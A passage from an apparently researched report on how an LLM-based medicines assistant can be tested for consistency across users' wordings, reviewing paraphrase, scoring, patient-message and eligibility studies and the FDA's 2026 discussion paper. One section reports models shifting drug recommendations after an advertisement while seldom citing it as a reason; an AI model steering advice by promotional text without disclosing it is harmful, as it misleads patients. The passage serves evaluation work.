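Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had seen some of the original questions during training and partly memorized the answers. More models lost accuracy on the older benchmarks, which would fit, but with only six benchmarks the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant. Accuracy may also have fallen because GPT-4o mini damaged some of the questions when it reworded them. The researchers had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand. They offer two indirect signs of quality: the first and fifth paraphrases produced the same average accuracy (54%), and the number of different answers rose steadily as they added paraphrases. Neither is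 convincing, because every paraphrase might be equally likely to damage a question, and adding another wording can never reduce the number of different answers to a question.

The models answered without writing out any reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers let them reason five times and take a majority vote. Only some models could do this reliably, and their accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency fell by about 7%. This result may not apply to newer models, which are trained specifically to reason before answering.

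### The dispute over scoring

A model can also look unstable because the scoring software marks its answers incorrectly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, presenting each question in 12 templates. The templates varied the instructions and layout, for example by labelling the options with numbers instead of letters, but did not change the question.

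Hua and colleagues scored most of the answers in two ways. The first was each benchmark's usual, rigid method. For multiple-choice questions, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without checking a full reply. This can go wrong if the template leads the model to begin with other words, such as "The answer is". For questions about stories, the software counts the words the reply shares with the expected answer, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the expected answer is "50 years". The second method used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

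The rigid method marked many correct answers wrong, and its scores varied much more across templates than the model judge's did. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rigid method put the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 between 25% and 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points with the rigid method and about half a point with the model judge. For Llama 2, an older model, switching to the model judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 and raised the average score from 37% to 56%.

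The rankings also became steadier, though not on every benchmark. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings from different templates, where 1 means the same order every time. The last column is from a separate check in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Ranking correlation, rigid method | Ranking correlation, model judge | Questions whose mark changed between templates |
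|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 14% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 48% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 34% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 32% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | none available | 0.81 | 12% |

On MATH, the rigid method did as well as the judge because the software could recognise equivalent expressions. Rigid scoring is therefore not always the problem, and a carefully written program can grade well.

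Even when students marked the answers, 80 of the 300 questions they checked (27%) were answered correctly in some templates and incorrectly in others. Hua and colleagues regard this as high agreement and conclude that templates have little effect on correctness, which is fair as a description of average scores. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed between templates because the questions it newly got wrong were balanced by others it newly got right. But the marks still changed for 7 of the 50 sampled questions, and a user with one particular question doesn't benefit from improved answers to others.

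Some of the changes may come from the grading. The student graders disagreed fairly often about the answers on stories, and they were told to mark ambiguous answers wrong. They agreed closely on GPQA Diamond, so most of the 48% there probably reflects real changes in the model's answers. Those questions are very difficult for a model as small as Gemma 2, so it must often have been guessing, and a change in layout can easily change a guess.

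*Flaw or Artifact?* kept the questions the same, so it responds more to the early work on format and instructions than to Lunardi and colleagues, who gave their models identical instructions with every paraphrase. Rigid scoring therefore cannot easily explain why their paraphrases scored lower, but it may have added noise. Their software read only the model's most probable next token. It gave Llama 3.1 8B 66% on ARC-Challenge and Ministral 8B 58%, while Hua and colleagues measured about 83% for both. The two studies used different instructions and somewhat different sets of questions, but gaps this large suggest that the stricter software missed many correct answers, which may also explain some of these models' apparent inconsistency.

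### Changes to patients' messages

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the case of the medicines assistant because it altered messages about health. It used 61 summaries of cancer patients with a question attached and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The researchers made nine kinds of change meant to preserve the medical facts. A small language model added hesitant or dramatic language and swapped or removed signs of gender, while simple software inserted typing errors, extra spaces and exclamation marks or changed the capital letters.

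Four models then answered three yes-or-no questions about each message: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in to be seen, and whether they needed a test, a referral or something similar. The models were GPT-4, two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, which its developer built for medicine. The table gives results for seven of the nine changes, averaged over the four models and both sets of messages. The last column counts only shifts towards managing at home.

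| Change to the message | Changed answers on managing at home | Changed answers on coming in | Net shift towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9% | 5.4% | 6.5 points |
| Hesitant language | 9.8% | 1.8% | 3.0 points |
| Gender swapped | 7.8% | 1.7% | 5.2 points |
| Gender removed | 7.4% | 2.7% | 3.1 points |
| Typing errors | 7.0% | 3.1% | 1.0 point (not significant) |
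| Exclamation marks | 6.8% | 2.5% | 3.5 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4% | 0.9% | 3.6 points |

Changing the wording of patients' messages changed an average of 7% to 9% of the models' answers. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes this figure as the increase in advice to manage at home, but the shift towards less care was smaller. Most of the wording changes still produced a real shift, and according to the doctors' answers, some of the patients whom the models newly advised to stay at home needed care. Typing errors changed answers about as often as removing gender did, but in no reliable direction, so most of those changes would not show up in an average over all messages.

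The changes affected some patients more than others. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. According to MIT News, the models were also more likely to tell women to manage at home, even when the researchers removed every sign of gender from the message. The models may have inferred gender from other clues, since the study also found gaps between patients the models took to be men and those they took to be women.

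The evidence on other groups is more indirect. Gourabathina and colleagues used typing errors and extra spaces to imitate people with limited English or little computer experience, and hesitant language to imitate people with health anxiety. Nobody from these groups wrote the messages. People writing in a second language also choose different words and grammar, which random typing errors do not reproduce.

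Dramatic and hesitant language may also change the meaning. The dramatic versions were supposed to include words like "really" and "very", and the hesitant versions words like "possibly" and "maybe". A patient who reports "really bad" pain is describing a slightly different symptom from one who reports "bad" pain, and a doctor might reasonably treat them differently. These two changes produced the two largest percentages in the table. The results for extra spaces and typing errors are smaller, but they are harder to attribute to a change in meaning.

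Asking people with medical training to read the same messages is one way to settle the matter. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the three questions from 36 medical students, three of whom read each of the 800 texts. The paper reports that changes of gender and style affected the models' advice more than the students'. The students were more sensitive to format. They recommended fewer tests and more care at home when a language model had turned a case into a summary or a conversation, while the models did not shift in this way.

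The first of these findings is weaker than it looks because the researchers measured stability using mutual information, which is how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. Mutual information cannot be larger than the variety in the answers. A model that always says "no" never changes its answer, but its mutual information is zero. The models in this study almost never advised patients to manage at home, while the students did so far more often. If a model gives that advice in 2% of cases, its mutual information can be at most 0.14 bits; for students who give it in 39% of cases, the maximum is 0.96 bits. The students could therefore score higher even if they changed their answers more often.

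The students also disagreed with one another a good deal, more than the models did. No student saw two versions of the same case, so none could recognise a repeated case, but this means every comparison is between different people. The study does not show that doctors would have ignored the changes in style. But a doctor has no medical reason to react to a few extra spaces, and a patient would be right to expect a medicines assistant to ignore them too.

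### An advertisement before the question

The text around a question can influence an answer even if the user's wording stays the same. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested this with drug advertisements, in a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that HealthDay (2026) summarises. They gave 33 medical scenarios to 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Four experiments produced more than 258,000 responses.

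The models selected the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 48% of the time with it, so about one response in eight changed in the advertiser's favour. In four cases, the models went from never selecting a drug to selecting it every time. Their explanations repeated 53% of the advertisement's claims, but only 30% of the responses mentioned the advertisement as a reason.

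The advertisements mostly changed which of several reasonable treatments a model preferred. They did not lead the models to recommend more drugs or supplements that lacked supporting evidence. A grader would therefore mark the answers right with or without the advertisement, so an accuracy test would miss the effect, as would consistency measures that compare marks. The tester would have to compare which drug the model recommended in each case.

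Whether this matters for a certificate depends on the product. If the medicines assistant never shows advertisements and reads only official leaflets, it should not encounter the situation tested in the experiment. If the company later sells advertising space or lets the assistant search the web, the assistant could encounter promotional text in ordinary use. The result is also evidence about how models handle irrelevant material in general, because the models did not fully discount promotional text even when it was labelled "advertisement".

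### Errors that do not vary

Some errors stay the same every time, so repeated testing makes a tool look more reliable than it is. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found such errors in answers to eligibility questions. They have a commercial interest in the result because their company, Aethis, sells software that applies legal rules without using a language model to make the decision. They have published their test cases and code, which lets others check the result.

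One of their tests uses an invented law about who may fly a spacecraft. The relevant rules form a chain of exceptions:

1. An applicant needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
2. Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt from that requirement.
3. Their exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
4. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies under the fourth rule if they meet the law's other conditions. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's leading models in early 2026, rejected this applicant every time. Simpson and colleagues think the model treated the exemption for experienced pilots as though it also depended on age.

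In March 2026, the model decided 61 of 68 such cases correctly. The researchers ran each of the other seven ten times, and all 70 answers were wrong. They calculate with 95% confidence that the chance of a right answer on any attempt was below 4.2%, but this pools the seven cases. For any single case, ten wrong answers only show that the chance was below about 26%. Another table in the paper records one right answer in three on a case of the same type, so the failures may not have been so uniform. Even so, the model was clearly not switching back and forth between two answers, and taking a majority vote would not have corrected the errors.

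All seven errors were refusals of people who qualified. The researchers used the same text each time, with the applicant's details in a fixed list, so the experiment does not show whether rewording a case would have changed the answer.

The researchers changed the instructions, telling the model to consider each exemption independently and warning it about chains of exceptions. This slightly reduced the original problem, with the number of qualified applicants rejected falling from seven to four. But the model now accepted 20 applicants who did not qualify, including some with 499 flight hours or an expired medical certificate, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. When the researchers ran the new instructions again, the totals were the same but some of the individual errors were different, whereas the original errors had been stable.

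GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from the same period, was right on all 68 cases with the original instructions and on all but one with the new ones, so the damage was specific to one model. Simpson and colleagues present the result as a trade-off between two types of error that better instructions may not be able to avoid, but they systematically tested only one alternative, which is too little to support that claim. They had planned three others, including one with worked examples, but had not run them by July 2026. The experiment does show that a sensible-looking correction to the instructions can do far more harm than the fault it was meant to fix.

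When the researchers repeated the original test in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right. They used the same model name and, they report, the same instructions and testing software. They conclude that Anthropic had changed the model without announcing it, which is plausible because a model that had failed ten times out of ten on each case would hardly get six of them right by luck. A difference in the testing software could also explain the result. An earlier version cut off some of GPT-5.3's replies and counted them as errors, which lowered the model's score on 11 insurance cases from seven to three. The researchers also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4 because they could not reproduce it.

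### Evidence on current models

The same paper contains the clearest sign that a recent model can still depend heavily on format. Simpson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on a task from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, that asks whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue. With the standard prompt, which includes several worked examples, the model got 83 of 154 clauses right (54%), little better than chance, because it answered "yes" to almost everything. When the researchers removed the examples and kept the rule, the clause and the question, it got 143 right (93%).

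A more lenient grader would not have closed this gap of 39 percentage points, because "yes" was the wrong answer. The standard prompt was not defective in itself, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% and 97% with it. GPT-5.4 showed the same tendency to say "yes" on four other tasks, but the researchers tried the shorter prompt on only one. A company building on GPT-5.4 could find a problem like this before certification and choose the better prompt, but only if it looked for the problem. A prompt that works well with one model may also fail with its replacement.

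The evidence on users' own wording is older. The health messages went to GPT-4 and models of similar age. Lunardi and colleagues' best model dates from November 2024, and Hua and colleagues' newest from April 2025. Even the 2026 comparison of wordings by Faghih and colleagues used older or smaller models. These studies establish that ordinary rewording can change a model's answer, but their percentages are poor estimates for a product built on a current model. The advertising study is recent, but HealthDay names the companies without giving the model versions.

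Yoon and colleagues tested added negations, and Song and colleagues tested reordered options. Both experiments included newer models, which evidently still miss some important differences and react to some irrelevant ones. Neither experiment measures what happens when a patient asks the same question in different words.

There is a reason to expect the effect to shrink as models improve. If a tool answers a set of questions in *K* phrasings each, every question that it does not answer correctly throughout must account for at least one wrong answer. It follows that:

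all-phrasings accuracy ≥ 1 − *K* × (1 − mean accuracy)

With ten phrasings and a mean accuracy of 90%, the right-hand side is zero, which is why Tool B could get at least one phrasing of every question wrong. At a mean accuracy of 99%, the formula guarantees that a tool answers at least 90% of the questions correctly in all ten phrasings. But the formula needs the mean over all the phrasings, and most published scores come from one wording per question. If a model scores higher on the original wording than on the rephrasings, as most of those that Lunardi and colleagues tested did, using its published score would make the guarantee too strong.

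## How to build a test with many phrasings

An assessor has to build a test battery to find out how the medicines assistant handles users' own wording. A badly built battery can make a good tool look unreliable or miss a weakness.

### Choosing the questions

Before anyone words a question, the assessor writes a short specification of the person's situation and what the reply must include. For the ibuprofen question, the assessor might specify that the person takes warfarin now, wants ibuprofen for pain and has not asked a doctor, and that the reply must advise against combining the two without professional advice. Every phrasing has to match this specification, which also serves as the answer key.

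The questions should come from what people ask, for example from the records of a pharmacy helpline. A random sample of those records can be used to estimate overall accuracy, but it will contain few questions about dangerous drug combinations. If these make up 2% of what people ask, a sample of 500 will include about ten. The assessor can include more of them and weight the results to correct for this. Suppose the test has 200 questions on dangerous combinations and 300 on everything else, and the assistant answers 80% of the first group and 95% of the second correctly. Its raw score is 89%, but weighting the two groups by how often people ask them gives 94.7%. The assessor should also report the score for each group, because the weighted score barely reflects the assistant's errors on dangerous combinations.

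Questions written from the leaflets have answers that are easy to find, but a battery made only of these leaves out questions that the leaflets don't answer. The right reply to those is to say that the leaflets don't answer them and refer the person to a pharmacist. To check coverage, a second person can take a hundred fresh helpline questions and count how many fit no category in the battery.

### Collecting phrasings

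Phrasings can come from templates, a language model, experts or real users.

| Source | Main advantage | Typical failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with gaps for the medicines' names | Cheap, and the assessor controls exactly what changes | Few sentence shapes, some of them unnatural | Read a random sample of the completed sentences |
| Paraphrases by a language model | Cheap and more varied | Tidy prose, near-copies and accidental changes of meaning | Remove near-copies and have people check the meaning |
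| Rewriting by pharmacists | The meaning usually survives | Experts include the facts that patients forget | Compare length and content with real messages |
| Logs of real users | Real spelling, slang and omissions | The right answer may be unclear, and the messages contain private health details | Remove identifying details and have pharmacists write a new answer key |

Logs are the best guide to how people write, but they are biased towards people who already use the product. Users who got poor answers may have left or learned to word their questions differently. For a new product with no logs, the assessor can recruit people, describe a situation and ask what they would type. Some will copy the description's wording, so pictures of the medicine packets may work better.

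A sensible first step is to study real messages and note the styles that occur, such as brand names, missing punctuation or a long story before the question. Pharmacists or a language model can then write every question in each style. Worst-phrasing accuracy and the spread both require this complete grid of questions and styles. Each phrasing should carry a label for its source and style. If the assistant fails only on the machine-written paraphrases, the paraphrases may be at fault.

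The assessor also needs repeated runs to separate the effect of wording from the variation between answers to the same wording. If a test has 500 questions with ten phrasings each, running one phrasing of each question five times and the other nine once produces 7,000 answers.

### What people type in a real conversation

A test made of single messages still leaves out much of what happens when someone asks for advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* with 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom, measured how much. Participants read medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source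 they would normally use.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

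Rewording explains only part of this gap of about 60 percentage points. Participants often left out symptoms, and some did not pass on a condition the model had suggested. But wording mattered in at least one case, in which two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

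The participants were acting out situations and were not ill themselves, and all three models date from 2024, so a current model may ask better questions. The trial still shows that accuracy on a complete, written case can be a very poor estimate of what users achieve. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patient, but these simulated conversations did not predict the failures they saw with people. An assessor therefore cannot assume that simulated users can replace human participants.

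The test battery should include incomplete messages. A person on warfarin might ask only "nurofen ok for a bad back?" The correct reply is to ask about other medicines or to list the people who should avoid ibuprofen. Because that differs from the correct reply to the original question, the message needs its own specification and answer key and should not be treated as another phrasing. Some test items should also be whole conversations, in which the person mentions the warfarin three messages later.

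### Checking that the meaning has survived

Rephrasing a question can slightly change its meaning, and these changes are easy to miss. If the original question is whether a patient can take ibuprofen with warfarin, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood thinner?" leaves out which blood thinner. "I took ibuprofen with my warfarin" comes from someone who has already combined them and needs to know what to watch for. One good check is to show each phrasing to two pharmacists who have not seen the original and ask them to write down the correct answer. If their answers don't match the answer key, the assessor corrects the phrasing or drops it.

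Checking that every reworded version keeps the same correct answer is slow, but all-phrasings accuracy depends heavily on it. Suppose 2% of the reworded versions accidentally have a different correct answer. With nine reworded versions of each question, about 17% of questions will have at least one bad version. A perfect tool, marked against the original answer key, would have an all-phrasings accuracy of only about 83%, although its mean accuracy would still be about 98%.

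A cheaper check uses software to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) compared how far meaning-preserving and meaning-changing edits move an embedding, in pilots on HotpotQA, a public set of questions and Wikipedia passages. The meaning-changing edits moved the embedding farther in 98% to 100% of cases for long paragraphs, but in only 20% to 30% for short adversarial queries.

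People usually send a medicines assistant short questions, so a filter that accepts any rewording with a nearby embedding would probably reject good phrasings and let bad ones through. The pilots measured embeddings and did not test whether any product answered correctly. But many products use embeddings to find documents, and Koomullil explains how one synonym can move a query far enough to change which documents the software retrieves. So an assistant might miss the warning because the word "nurofen" led it to the wrong leaflet.

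People also need to check variations written by a language model. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) reports that independent raters reviewed 24 machine-written variations, and their majority verdict matched the intended type for 23. That is a good result, but because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be as low as 82%. Even one bad phrasing in 24 would be too many for a battery with ten phrasings per question.

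Every assessor should adopt Vardi and Sedoc's rule that whether a variation is reasonable must not depend on whether it changes the model's recommendation. A company that has failed will look for faults in the phrasings that its product got wrong. Some of its complaints may be justified, but if the assessor removes only phrasings from that group, the score can only rise. A fair review mixes the disputed phrasings with others that the product answered correctly, without telling the reviewers which are which.

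### Adding edits that change the answer

The battery also needs edits that change the meaning, to catch a tool that ignores the wording. The assessor changes one fact in each specification, for example by saying that the person stopped taking warfarin last year or that the painkiller is paracetamol.

An edit can fail to change the answer. Replacing ibuprofen with aspirin leaves the bleeding risk in place, so an assistant that repeats its warning is right. The pharmacists should answer the edited versions without seeing the originals, as they did for the phrasings. The assessor should also balance edits that add a danger with edits that remove one. If every edit removes a danger, the test measures only whether the assistant can withdraw a warning. The edited questions need the same mix of styles as the originals, or an assistant could do well by treating long, untidy messages as dangerous.

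Reworded prompts and prompts that change the task need separate scores. IFEval++, which has 541 instructions with ten related prompts each, combines both kinds in a single figure. According to the AI vendor OwnYourAI, 46 models scored between 18.3% (GPT-5) and 61.8% (a very small Qwen model) lower on reliability across the related prompts than on ordinary accuracy. This is evidence that success on one instruction does not guarantee success on similar ones, but the drop cannot be attributed to rewording alone because some of the prompts changed the task's constraints or context.

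### Tests without an answer key

Writing an answer key for thousands of questions is expensive, and some questions have no agreed answer. Software engineers met the same problem long before language models and developed metamorphic testing. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should, without needing to know the correct output for either input. For example, someone testing a program that calculates sines may not know the sine of 1.234, but does know that

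sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*)

If the program gives different results for the two sides, beyond rounding, at least one of them is wrong.

In 2020 Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software. One type of test checks that the output stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, changing the city in a message about an airline should not change whether the software calls the message positive or negative. Another type checks that the output does not move in the wrong direction, so adding an insult should not make the message look more positive. A third type uses simple questions with known answers. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as those without it.

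Several relations would suit the medicines assistant. It should give the same verdict on taking ibuprofen with warfarin as on taking warfarin with ibuprofen. It should give the same dose whether a patient is described as weighing 50 kg or 110 lb. If the kidneys clear a medicine from the body, worse kidney function should not raise the maximum dose. A tester can generate thousands of these checks without asking a pharmacist to answer each question, although a pharmacist should approve the relations. The kidney relation, for instance, applies only if nothing else about the patient has changed.

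When two answers break a relation, the tester knows that something is wrong but may not know which answer to correct. Two wrong answers can also satisfy the relation. For example, an assistant that always gives the same wrong dose passes the check on kilograms and pounds. These tests can therefore expose faults with little effort, but they cannot support a claim about accuracy by themselves.

Vardi and Sedoc use consistency as evidence in a harder case, when a model recommends one of two options and nobody can say which is right. Suppose a manager asks whether a pharmacy chain should offer the assistant on its website or in its app first. Their procedure has four levels:

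1. Ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the model keeps its preference.
2. Make changes that should not affect the decision, such as swapping the order of the options.
3. Make the situation more specific, for example by adding that most customers are over 70.
4. Move to a broader or related situation, such as a supermarket chain.

A recommendation that fails at either of the first two levels has "no warrant". One that first fails at the third level has conditional warrant, one that first fails at the fourth has basic warrant, and one that passes all four has strong warrant. The distinction is useful because a changed recommendation at the third level may be sensible. The manager learns from it that the advice depends on a fact the question left out.

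The evidence for these categories comes from 100 questions on 22 topics and another 40 that experts had sorted or checked in advance. On the 40 questions, six models received higher average ratings where the experts expected more warrant, and the trend was statistically supported for five. On the 100 questions, recommendations with stronger ratings also tended to be the ones independent people agreed on. This held for all seven models tested and was statistically significant for six.

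People can agree on a bad recommendation, and a model with a stable prejudice could earn the highest rating. Vardi and Sedoc treat warrant as distinct from truth, so they do not claim that a high rating proves a recommendation is good. Their "reliance certificate" describes one recommendation by one model, and another implementation of the tests may rate it differently. For the medicines assistant, where most questions have a right answer, the procedure would at most supplement the answer key.

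### Fixing the grading

The marking rules have to be final before the assistant answers anything. They should settle borderline cases, such as a reply that gives the right warning but surrounds it with so much reassurance that a reader could miss it, and they must apply equally to every phrasing. Otherwise, a difference between graders can look like an effect of the wording.

The wording of a user's message may influence a grader who sees it, perhaps leading them to mark a brief reply more generously when the question was hurried. One remedy is to show the grader only the specification and the reply. The assessor can test for this influence by attaching the same reply to several phrasings of a question and checking whether the marks differ.

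Occasional grader mistakes accumulate across phrasings, just as faulty paraphrases do. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of right answers at random reduces a perfect tool's mean accuracy to 99%, but its all-phrasings accuracy over ten phrasings to about 90%. People should therefore recheck every question that a tool failed in only one or two phrasings, along with a random sample of the questions it passed in every phrasing. Rechecking only the failures would bias the score upward.

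### Keeping part of the battery secret

A company that knows the test questions can tune its product to them. According to the FDA's summary of an advisory committee meeting on generative AI, one speaker warned that standard test sets allow large comparisons but risk overfitting, which means fitting a model too closely to the test.

The assessor can publish a fifth of the questions, with all their phrasings, to show developers the format, and keep the rest secret. All phrasings of a question must stay in the same set, because a company that sees five phrasings of every question can prepare the answers even if the assessor keeps the other five secret.

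The questions are hard to keep secret because the assistant runs on servers owned by the company or a model supplier, which may record every message. Each use of the battery can therefore reveal part of it. To check for this, the assessor can add new questions each time and compare the scores on old and new ones. If the assistant gets 95% of 400 old questions right but only 88% of 200 new ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The new questions might be harder, so the assessor should also give both sets to a model that cannot have seen either.

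Secret questions also create a fairness problem, because a company cannot challenge a faulty phrasing it never sees. An independent pharmacist could hear the company's objections and inspect the disputed questions without releasing them.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the most detailed official discussion so far of how such a battery might work for medical products. It is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance, and the agency says the paper does not express even proposed expectations about the evidence companies should submit. It sets no pass mark, number of phrasings or sample size.

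*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's paper as saying that the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large" for traditional testing to be practical. This is the reason for a new approach, and it also makes a battery necessary. The agency looks to medical training for an alternative. Examiners cannot present a doctor with every possible case, so they test a set of competencies and then observe the doctor at work. For a device, the equivalent would be "benchmarking", which means testing outside the clinic, followed by "clinical confirmation". Both would apply to the product as users meet it, not only to the underlying model.

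The amount of testing would depend on risk, which the paper places on two axes. One runs from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, gives some of the paper's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high. A product for patients may rank higher than the same product for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. The medicines assistant's answers about warfarin would therefore probably rank high. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not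 define which products count as medical devices, so it is unclear whether the assistant is one.

Benchmarking would cover up to ten elements, chosen to suit the device. The table follows the summary by Innolitics.

| Code | Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|---|
| S.1 | Recognising danger | Whether the device escalates in time, without sending everyone to hospital |
| S.2 | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing legitimate questions |
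| S.3 | Uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| E.1 | Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, interactions and special groups of patients |
| E.2 | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and conclusions drawn too early |
| E.3 | Calculation | Doses by weight and kidney function, units, implausible values |
| E.4 | Communication | Whether patients can understand the reply, and coercive language |
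| R.1 | Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, input order, long conversations |
| R.2 | Subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| A.1 | Acting through other software | Planning, errors by tools, human approval before irreversible steps |

Element R.1 deals with rephrasing. It covers repetition, order and wording, so a single score could hide a serious weakness in one of them. The paper sets no number, so a company could test three paraphrases or thirty, and report either mean accuracy or all-phrasings accuracy.

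R.1's examples do not include edits that change the correct answer. An assistant that warned about every mention of warfarin could do very well on R.1, and testers would have to catch the fault elsewhere, perhaps with the interactions in E.1 or the doses in E.3. They would be more likely to notice it if they tested paraphrases of each question together with edits that change its meaning. Dialect and literacy affect how people word their questions, so R.2 is a useful addition to R.1, but only if the test messages come from people in those dialect and literacy groups or closely resemble what they write.

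The paper's ideas about testing match several of the steps above. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that companies would fix the scope of testing, scoring rules, expert graders and acceptance criteria in advance. According to Innolitics, the graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer, even when the grader is a language model. This would rule out the common shortcut of using the same developer's model to write and mark the answers.

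The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the agency uses "benchmarking" mainly for published, reusable tests. These make products easier to compare, but developers can train on them. Innolitics says the paper recognises this danger and the risks that a test becomes too easy or does not represent real use. The agency has asked the public whether qualified third parties could hold test data in confidence and run parts of the assessment, which is one possible solution.

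Clinical confirmation is meant to catch what benchmarking misses. Innolitics lists five methods, in increasing order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. The company runs the device on records of real patients' inputs.
2. The device works alongside normal care, but nobody acts on its outputs.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge its performance on real cases.
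5. The company runs a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the last. Bean and colleagues' results are a reason to require at least the third for a product the public uses directly, and to be careful even then, because trained actors know which symptoms to report, whereas the participants in that trial often left some out. Wilson Sonsini notes that the agency raises the possibility of assessing the person and the AI together, as that trial did. The paper's open questions include how many cases a company would need and whether monitoring after sale could make up for weaker evidence before it.

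Formal guidance may take years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed long after, according to Covington. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the head of the agency's digital health centre has said formal guidance is the goal this time too. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the public sent more than 500 comments, with competing views on the best approach.

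### Other official and commercial schemes

NIST's draft AI 800-2, published in January 2026, describes voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers the part of a test battery that software can run, not user trials like the one by Bean and colleagues.

The 2025 consultation version of the Singapore Infocomm Media Development Authority's starter kit for testing applications built on language models was organised around four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are messages written to make a product misbehave. A man with a sore back who types "nurofen" isn't trying to make the product misbehave, so a product could resist every adversarial prompt and still give him the wrong answer.

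In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched a commercial test for finished language-model applications, including chatbots and tools that look up documents. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* lists what the test can measure: correct answers, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries. The list does not include rewording, since "factual consistency" usually means that a reply agrees with its source documents. A company that wants to know how its product handles users' phrasings would have to ask BSI whether the test covers them.

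BSI gives customers an evaluation of their product's results, strengths and weaknesses. The certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust that Biometric Update describes belong to a separate scheme, which assesses how a company manages the risks of an AI product. The mark would therefore not be evidence that the medicines assistant answers questions correctly, whether they are asked in one wording or several.

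## What a test with many phrasings must show

An assessor with a test battery then has to decide which results would support premise 4, that the tool will also be right in the wordings users choose. A battery with thousands of answers can provide weaker evidence than its size suggests, because ten answers to one question carry less information than one answer to each of ten questions. Supporting a claim about every question also takes far more answers than supporting a claim about the average.

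### Correlated answers

If the medicines assistant answers one phrasing of the ibuprofen question correctly, it will probably answer the next one correctly too. Let *r* be the correlation between the marks for two phrasings of the same question. It is 1 if the two marks always agree, and 0 if one mark gives no information about the other. For *m* questions in *k* phrasings each,

effective sample = *mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

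This is the number of unrelated questions, asked once each, that would measure mean accuracy equally well. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each mark has variance *v*, the average of *k* marks has variance *v*/*k* when the marks are unrelated, and *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* when each pair has correlation *r*. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one household.

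With *m* = 500 questions, *k* = 20 phrasings of each and *r* = 0.6, the assessor collects 10,000 answers, but they carry as much information as 10,000/12.4, or about 806, independent ones. As *k* grows, the effective sample approaches *m*/*r*, so adding phrasings cannot raise it above about 833.

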